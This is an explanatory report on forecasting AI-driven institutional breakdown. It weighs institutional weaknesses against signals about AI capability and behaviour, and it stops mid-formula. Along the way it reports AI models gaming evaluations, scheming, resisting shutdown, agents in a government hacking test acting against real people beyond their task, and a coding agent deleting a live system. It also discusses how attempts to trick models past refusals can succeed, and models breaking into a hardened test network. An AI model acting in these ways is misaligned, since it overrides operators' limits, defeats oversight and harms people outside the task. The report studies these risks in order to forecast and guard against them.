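# Structural Indicators and Actor-Level Signals in Forecasting AI-Enabled Institutional Breakdown

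## What are structural indicators and actor-level signals?

Forecasters of AI catastrophe try to estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause very great harm, and how soon. Part of that work concerns the institutions a society depends on, such as courts, hospitals, central banks, grid operators and welfare offices. An institution may fail because of a powerful shock, an existing weakness or, in most real cases, some of both, so forecasters can collect two kinds of evidence. An *actor-level signal* is evidence about what a particular actor, such as a developer, state, criminal group or AI system, can do, intends to do or is doing. A *structural indicator* is a measure of a lasting condition of an institution or system that makes it more or less likely to fail under stress. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on actor-level signals, especially the capabilities of the newest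 models. A rival view is that forecasters should also track the weaknesses of the institutions that would be affected.

### A benefits agency, seen both ways

Michigan's health department has begun using an AI tool to review cases in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, before benefits are paid. The tool runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Within three months it had completed 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in possible payment errors, according to Suzanne Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Staff still make every decision. Suppose the department let the supplier's system decide instead.

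Much of the information an analyst would then need is about actors, including how often the model misreads a pay slip, whether Google might change or withdraw the model, and who might attack it. Michigan has not disclosed how often the present tool flags a case wrongly. In January 2025 a cyberattack compromised a system at Conduent, a contractor that runs benefits technology for many US states. Support payments stalled for days and four states were affected, according to The Record's *Government IT contractor Conduent says 'third-party compromise' caused outages*. The Record later reported that a ransomware gang called SafePay had claimed the attack the following month. This was a conventional computer outage, but a supplier of AI decisions would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

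Other facts concern the agency, and would be much the same whichever model it bought. One is whether its auditors and managers can find out how the system reaches a decision. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, and according to Kevin De Liban, who sued the state over it, nobody on staff could explain its mechanics until more than a year and a half later (Axios, *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Another is whether the agency can go back to doing the work by hand. Michigan's health department can review only a fairly small number of cases manually. A third is whether the agency can change supplier. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), responding to a fraud audit, wrote that an aging system and "vendor dependence" had affected its ability to make necessary changes. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues in *Outsourced & Automated*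 (2023) that an AI system differs from most things a government buys because it displaces some of the agency's own judgement.

The earlier history of that unemployment agency shows why an analyst would want both lists. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it let a program called MiDAS, far cruder than today's AI, identify fraud and assess penalties in about 50,000 cases involving 40,000 people. A state review of 22,000 of the fraud findings later concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 other cases, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. A single practice, averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, accounted for 72% of these reversals. The averaging was a fact about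 the system that proper testing could have revealed, while the agency was responsible for letting it continue for nearly two years and for staff involvement that still left almost half the reviewed findings unsound.

### What counts as breakdown

*Institutional breakdown* means an institution's sudden or gradual loss of the ability to perform its core function or to control how it does so. The Conduent outage was a small, short example of sudden breakdown. Payments stopped, the failure was obvious, and engineers restored the service.

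Gradual loss is harder to see. Australia's parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to weigh a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the responsible agencies did not update their software. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reported the ombudsman's finding that the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 9,642 people from April 2022 to July 2024. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that officials had wrongly assumed the people drafting the law knew how the automated system worked. The agencies had lost control over their own decisions, even though their offices stayed open and their computers kept running.

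There is no agreed, measurable definition of AI-enabled institutional breakdown. The closest is the definition of an "AI disaster" that Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. It describes a serious incident that disrupts the working of a whole community or society and that may strain its own resources to the limit or beyond. The draft sets no numerical threshold for people affected or days of disruption, and it leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

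Some laws do set numerical thresholds, and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The European Union's rules on computer failures at financial firms use lower and more varied thresholds, including 100,000 clients affected, more than 10% of users affected, or a disruption of over 24 hours. These financial thresholds are hard to apply to welfare agencies. The Conduent outage lasted well over 24 hours, but the Australian cancellations affected far fewer than 100,000 people and involved no downtime to measure.

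Gomez and colleagues call such harms *standing conditions*, meaning they are ongoing, low in severity and spread across many people, with no clear start or single incident to isolate. Reporting rules based on discrete events will miss them. The researchers propose borrowing a method from finance, where banks track fraud losses against a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger for action would then be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, rather than its presence. The idea seems sound, but it needs agreed categories of harm and years of consistent counting, neither of which exists yet for AI.

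A forecast needs an outcome that can be scored. If one person says there is a 20% chance that AI will break a state's welfare system by 2030, and two readers in 2030 can honestly disagree about whether it happened, nobody can learn whether the forecast was good or which kind of evidence, structural or actor-level, would have led to a better one. A usable question about sudden failure might ask whether any US state will, before the end of 2028, leave more than 10% of its food-aid households unpaid for over seven days because an automated system failed. A question about gradual failure might ask whether a court or ombudsman will find that software unlawfully decided more than 5,000 cases. But under this second question, a country with no competent ombudsman would record no breakdowns. The answer depends on *oversight capacity*, the ability of a body to see what AI systems and their makers do,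 judge it and correct it in time. Where that capacity is weak, breakdowns may be more likely to happen and less likely to be recorded.

Even an official statistic can give a misleading picture of breakdown. Under a new US law, most states with a food-aid payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. Blake notes that this rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away; a separate measure covers them. A forecaster who used only the payment error rate to measure breakdown could conclude that an agency was improving while it was refusing food aid to eligible families.

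### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

National-security analysts have a stock formula that brings the two kinds of evidence together. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), applies it to AI:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that open a path to harm, and the Federation, a US think tank, breaks it down into intent × capability. Vulnerability covers the weak points in technology, institutions or oversight that let a threat take effect. Consequence is the harm that follows. Actor-level signals mostly help estimate threat, while structural indicators mostly help estimate vulnerability. Some structural indicators also help estimate consequence, since an agency that can revert to paper will suffer a shorter outage.

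Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, the risk is close to zero if any one of them is, however large the others are. The Federation gives the example of polio vaccination, which sharply reduced risk without eliminating the virus. AI forecasters therefore can't judge risk from a rise in capability alone, because the same rise creates different levels of risk for a well-defended institution and a brittle one.

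The Federation warns against reading the formula as a literal equation, because the factors influence one another as threat actors adapt. In a hypothetical case, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak agency and 10% of the time against a strong one. If attackers choose targets at random, and each agency faces a 10% chance of attack in a year, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.10. If they aim the same total effort at the weak agency alone, its chance of attack rises to 20% and the expected number is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. An analyst who multiplied average threat by average vulnerability would miss almost half the risk in the second case.

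The Federation describes how, with AI, vulnerability may generate threat as well as influence it, a worry it ties to the view that AI systems could become powerful agents in their own right. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as approval from human raters, and the system may learn to pursue the stand-in instead. If it can also recognise when it is being tested, it may learn to pass the tests and keep its faults. If an operator then gives it credentials, tools and access to important systems, its position is much like that of a disloyal employee. The attacker in this case comes from weak training and oversight rather than from outside. A single fact, such as a developer's poor monitoring, then raises both threat and vulnerability, so the formula no longer has separate terms to multiply.

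The evidence on how seriously to take this is disputed. In controlled experiments, models with broad goals have manipulated evaluations or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of the set-ups were artificial and may have invited the behaviour, and that a model that can act this way under specific conditions may still be unlikely to do so unprompted in real use.

### Borderline cases

The critics' distinction between what an actor can do and what it does also separates two research traditions that use the term "actors". Conflict researchers who study actors mostly record behaviour through *event data*, which are dated records of actions such as protests, threats and arrests, usually coded from news reports. AI forecasters mostly record capability through tests of what a model can do, and several developers have tied their safety commitments to capability thresholds in such tests. SafePay's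 claim of responsibility for the Conduent attack is evidence of behaviour, while a demonstration that an AI model can break into a contractor's network is evidence of capability, even if nobody attempts such an attack. Evidence that event data help predict wars would therefore not show that model test scores help predict institutional breakdown.

Market concentration can also be evidence about both structure and actors. *Market concentration* is the degree to which a few suppliers provide most of a good or service. It is a structural indicator because it is a lasting condition, but it also describes the position of particular companies. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* that at least 25 US states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the computer systems that control access to benefits, and that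 its Michigan contracts have been worth roughly $768 million since 2006. These contracts make many states dependent on the same company, so one fault or bankruptcy could affect many agencies at once, and they also give Deloitte bargaining power. To avoid counting the same contract list twice, a sensible rule is to classify each fact by what it is evidence for. The number of states that rely on one firm belongs with structure, while the firm's plans, conduct and technical ability belong with the actor.

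Structural indicators can be confused with *structural risk*, which refers to dangerous dynamics that arise as AI and society act on each other, such as races between rival developers. Kilian (2024) uses the term in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, which argues that the usual "actor-centric framework" for AI risk is too narrow. A structural indicator is a measurement rather than a type of risk, and it can be relevant to accidents and deliberate attacks as well as to structural risks.

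### How to score a warning

The same tests of success apply whichever evidence a forecaster prefers, and an example with ten imaginary agencies can explain them. All ten are working in January, and two have broken down by December. The *base rate*, meaning how often an event happens in a given class of cases before anyone considers specific evidence, is two in ten. In January, a model ranked the agencies from most to least at risk, and the two that later broke down were ranked first and fourth.

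Suppose the model's users issue a warning for the top four agencies. *Recall*, the share of events they warned about, is two out of two, or 100%. *Precision*, the share of warnings that proved correct, is two out of four, or 50%. If they warn only about the top agency, precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. How many agencies they should warn about depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

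*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks cases, without using a cutoff. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case where the event happened above a randomly chosen case where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two failures and eight survivors make sixteen pairs of one failure and one survivor. The failed agency in first place ranks above all eight survivors, and the one in fourth place ranks above six, so the model orders fourteen pairs correctly and its AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

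Adding an eleventh agency that had already broken down in January and never recovered would raise AUROC to 22 out of 24, about 0.92, because any model would rank it at the top. The model would be no better at predicting new breakdowns. Careful researchers therefore score *onset*, the start of a crisis in a previously stable place, separately from the continuation of an existing crisis. They also insist on an *out-of-sample test*, which uses cases that played no part in building the model, because with enough adjustment a model can fit almost any past data. Rapid progress in AI could well be a *structural break*, a change in the world after which relationships estimated from past data no longer hold, so even a good out-of-sample result may not last.

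The biggest problem is that failures are rare. If each survivor among the ten agencies is replaced by ten survivors, with the order kept, there are 82 agencies and still two failures. AUROC stays at 0.875, but users must now warn about 22 agencies to catch both failures, and precision falls from 50% to 9%. Models of political instability, which rank countries by their risk of events such as civil war, have the same problem. MiDAS had it too. Fraud is uncommon among benefit claimants, as the law professor Michele Gilman told Michigan Advance, and the program's precision was about 7% in the 22,000 findings that the state reviewed. Its recall is unknown because the review covered only people whom MiDAS had accused.

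## How far can the capabilities and behaviour of actors give warning?

Much of the early warning about AI now comes from the companies that build it. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer tests whether the model can do certain dangerous things, and may have promised what it will do if the model can. Other researchers look for AI systems that are already misbehaving, in experiments or in ordinary use. The tests provide actor-level signals about capability, and the research provides them about behaviour.

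### Thresholds and safeguards

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage catastrophic risk. Most of these rely on a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking to describe how such a commitment should work. The developer first identifies a way its model could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and works out the steps that would lead to it. It states how much of that risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable proxy for the risk, which could be a score on a test of laboratory skills, and another for the strength of its safeguards. If the model reaches the risk threshold,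 the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

A company that waits until a model crosses a threshold has no time to prepare, so Stelling and colleagues want a safety margin as well. One way to provide it is an earlier alert level, at which the company starts work on the safeguards. Suppose a company measures ability by the length of task a model can finish, sets its threshold at 100 hours, and needs six months to prepare. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in that time, so the alert level should be just over 31 hours. If the company tests only every two months, a model could pass the alert level the day after a test, so the level should be lowered to about 21 hours.

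In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6 Astra model because safety tests showed it had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) describes this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Days after the delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help companies prepare for automated attacks. It also trained Astra to resist misuse. When OpenAI tested the models on a set of attempts to trick them into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company set stricter limits on accounts it judged riskier.

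A persistent attacker could still get past a model that refuses 91.5% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors risky accounts across conversations, so the true figure could be much lower. Reaching the threshold also did not stop the company for long. OpenAI unveiled Astra on 3 September and launched a successor with the same Critical rating, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Forecasters should treat a crossed threshold as a sign that safeguards now matter more, not that the developer will hold the model back.

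Outsiders can infer more from these commitments when companies write them precisely. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. Most also left themselves discretion over major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

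These scores rate what companies had written a year ago, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do after a positive test, which limits what a forecaster can learn from the result. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

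A test score can also stay the same while the danger grows. Stelling and colleagues point out that a model may need stronger safeguards, even if it has not changed, when the software around it improves or a new method of attack appears. A company that monitored only capability would miss these changes in risk.

### Signs of loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a warning scheme based on behaviour. It borrows indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use to detect threats before they arrive. The paper applies this method to *loss of control*, a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. An "indicator" in this scheme is a behaviour that would, in theory, signal such a loss, and an "indication"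 is documented evidence of it. Although the paper calls them indicators, all seven are actor-level signals in this report's terms.

Three of the indicators concern how a system treats people: scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to behave; manipulation of vulnerable users or of its operators; and deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs. Self-preserving behaviour covers attempts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition means getting access, permissions or human help beyond what the operator allowed. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation. Model and behaviour drift is a gradual loss of good behaviour over successive rounds of use.

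Evidence on these indicators sets a warning level, from 0 to 5.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicator observed in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
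| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The level rises as a behaviour moves from the laboratory into real use, then as it becomes more common, and finally as it causes harm that operators cannot stop. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in both experiments and real deployments, which would put the world at level 2 or higher. Level 5 is the breakdown itself, so most of the remaining warning has to come from levels 3 and 4. Level 4 has four conditions, and an analyst who requires only one of them will declare it much sooner than one who requires all four.

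The levels also depend on how much people use AI. If use triples and systems misbehave at the same rate, incidents will triple too, and the level may go up although no system has become less safe. Counting incidents per million tasks would fix this, if companies published the number of tasks. The institute argues that governments should act on even a 5% chance of the worst case, but the levels do not correspond to probabilities, so readers can't tell whether level 3 means 5% or 0.05%.

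An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, would be hard to assign to a level. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a 2026 hacking test in which AI agents were given internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. This happened in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the people were outside the laboratory. The incident led AISI to pause its highest-risk hacking tests, which temporarily cut off some of the evidence on capability. AISI resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

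Most safety testing takes place before release, and Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, see the period after release as the main gap. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and investigation about how outsiders could detect loss of control from public information. One promising source is the conversations with AI systems that users post online. An observatory has already documented hundreds of incidents from these posts. Suspicious signs include an agent doing far more than its task requires, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Another source is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, though this is much harder for outsiders to see.

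Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours. No capability threshold would have flagged the agent, because anyone with permission can delete a system without exceptional skill. The researchers consider an agent that has legitimate access but goes beyond what its operators intended a more immediate risk than an AI system that escapes and gathers resources. They also heard that operators check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so part of the warning would have to come from monitoring the operators.

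Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed loss of control, so nobody has tested these detection methods on a real case. The precision and recall of both the methods and the institute's levels are therefore unknown.

### Measuring task length

The best argument for actor-level signals is that they can register change quickly and other people can check them. For example, an agency's dependence on one supplier may look much the same from one year to the next, but the length of task that supplier's models can finish would grow about tenfold in a year at the latest measured rate.

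That rate comes from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then give the tasks to an AI system and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In a simple form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

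In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, most in software and all with checkable answers.

A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try again, but a benefits office needs a much higher rate. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. These figures are illustrative because the real value of k varies, but they show why a model with a long horizon cannot necessarily be trusted to do a long job unsupervised.

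The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are also scarce, with only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set from January (METR, 2026) taking eight hours or more.

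Equal proportional increases in task length may not require equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for them. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the shorter tasks could overestimate how quickly AI systems will progress on the longer ones.

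It is less certain how far the trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models intensively. METR also gave the models it tested tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

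Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not compare METR's direct measurements. Even so, the gap is large enough that a forecast of what AI will do inside an ordinary institution should not start from the benchmark figure. A forecast about hacking might reasonably start closer to it, since the result of a break-in, like that of a software task, is easy to check.

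### Breaking into a test network

AISI's hacking tests are closer to a threat an institution might face. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it without human help.

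Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. It had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research system's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

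In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, so these results do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is clear. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

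Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also disabled a Windows feature that helps protect passwords, because the feature worked poorly in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most importantly, no human or AI defenders were investigating alerts or responding to the intrusion. In a real company, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra.

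Other conditions made the test harder. Zero Energy had no users for an attacker to deceive and no neglected old systems, both of which real networks have. AISI also thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It is therefore unclear whether the test overstates or understates the danger to a typical organisation. The test's network was also entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services, so the result may not apply to them.

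The value of a warning also depends on when it arrives. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model was public. OpenAI launched it about a week later and disclosed the Critical rating at launch, but outside organisations did not get AISI's independent evidence until 1 December, when the model was already on sale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then urged them to reassess their resilience.

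### From capability to harm

A capability test shows what an actor could do, but the risk also depends on intent, vulnerability and consequence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a group attacks a certain welfare agency this year, a 50% chance that the attackers break in, and a 10% chance that a break-in stops payments for more than a week. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. A new AI model that let every attack succeed would raise this only to 2%. If the agency turned out to have no way to pay people by hand, so that every break-in stopped payments for that long, the risk would be 10% even without the new model.

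Even within hacking, abilities can improve unevenly. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 and found a clear jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. A model that is good at finding new flaws threatens everyone who uses the software, including those who install every update, while one that is mainly better at exploiting flaws is probably most dangerous to organisations that are slow to fix known ones.

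Capability tests also provide almost no information about intent, which is one reason conflict forecasters use event data on what actors have done. Models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in real use.

Outsiders also often depend on developers for evidence. In October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

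### The record of capability forecasts

Better forecasts of AI capabilities would give institutions more time to prepare, but recent forecasts have been poor and have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

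Some forecasts greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected AI to reach a three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

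Todd says one big reason for underestimating progress was that, in early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, their errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to dozens of separate ones, and they might all overestimate progress if it slows next year.

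Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had a similar experience over a few weeks. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether Cotra was closer in January or in March.

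If a company underestimates the rate of progress, its model can reach a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Before the speed-up, task length had been doubling about every seven months. The imaginary company with a 100-hour threshold might have planned on that rate and set its alert at about 55 hours, to allow six months for its safeguards. With a true doubling time of 3.6 months, its model would get from 55 hours to 100 in about three months, and the safeguards would be three months late.

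These underestimates don't show that forecasts of harm are too low by a similar margin, because most of the questions Todd scored were about benchmarks and company revenue. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Anyone who had scaled up their economic forecasts to match the surprise in mathematics would have been less accurate. A model's effect on society also depends on the decisions of firms, agencies and attackers, which did not speed up as much as model scores did.

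The absence of a catastrophe so far also does not vindicate those who expected none. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, 18 months would still pass without one about 93% of the time. At 0.1% a year, the figure would be about 99.8%. Eighteen months without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence for choosing between these forecasts, although one implies fifty times the annual risk of the other.

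## Why might weak institutions matter as much as powerful AI?

Testing an AI model reveals little about the pressures on the people who release and rely on it. Several researchers argue that these pressures, and the condition of the institutions around a system, cause much of the danger. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) made an early version of this argument, using the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, contrary to early commentary blaming its vision system, but that engineers had turned off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

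When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. The two object that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. They argue for a third, structural perspective on two grounds. First, a technology changes the incentives of the people around it even when it works as designed. Second, in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person or company behaved better, because the others would still face the same incentives. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

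The second premise depends on how many actors there are. Suppose five rival developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system this year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, that chance falls only to 59%. If a regulator eases the competitive pressure so that each developer's chance falls to 10%, it falls to 41%. But if there were only one developer, reforming that company would remove the risk, while easing the pressure would only halve it.

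AI may also change the structure. In one scenario that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, AI helps a state track its rival's nuclear missiles and submarines. The rival can no longer be sure its weapons would survive a first strike, so in a crisis it has a reason to escalate early. The resulting war might involve no AI systems, and a forecaster who watched only for AI that malfunctions or falls into the wrong hands would miss it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to know how plausible this is.

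Kilian sorts such chains into three groups. Some start with structure. For example, programmers' custom of publishing their work freely may let a criminal obtain a powerful model and remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so what looks like simple misuse also has a structural cause. Others start with an AI system, such as the recommendation algorithms that many people blame for political polarisation. The third group consists of feedback loops, in which officials hand decisions to an AI system, its past decisions become its new inputs, and the officials gradually consider a narrower range of options.

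Kilian admits that this sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and reports that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category defined by especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by asking whether measuring the structure would have changed the forecast. At Uber it might have, because the engineers already felt the pressure when they switched off the brake.

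### How smaller harms could add up

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) sets out a fuller chain from weakened institutions to catastrophe. The first premise is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. The second is that these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the combined damage will be enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes a fairly mild future, in which no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the kind of AI system that most takeover scenarios require.

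Most of the work falls on the second premise. Bales supports it by describing how some harms could reduce society's ability to deal with the others:

- Inequality and unemployment may produce frustrated would-be elites and an alienated public, whose conflict with those in power weakens the state.
- Responding to AI harms uses up money and staff, much as Covid left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks.
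- Wealthy people who can pay for a private hospital have less reason to act when an accident shuts a public one.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

Problems that are manageable separately can overwhelm an agency's staff when they arrive together. An agency that can investigate 100 incidents a week could handle 80 hacking incidents a week, or 60 forged claims, without a backlog. If it faced both at once, 40 incidents a week would go uninvestigated.

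The harms may also reinforce one another in cycles. If every unit of harm weakens society enough to cause a further *r* units, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

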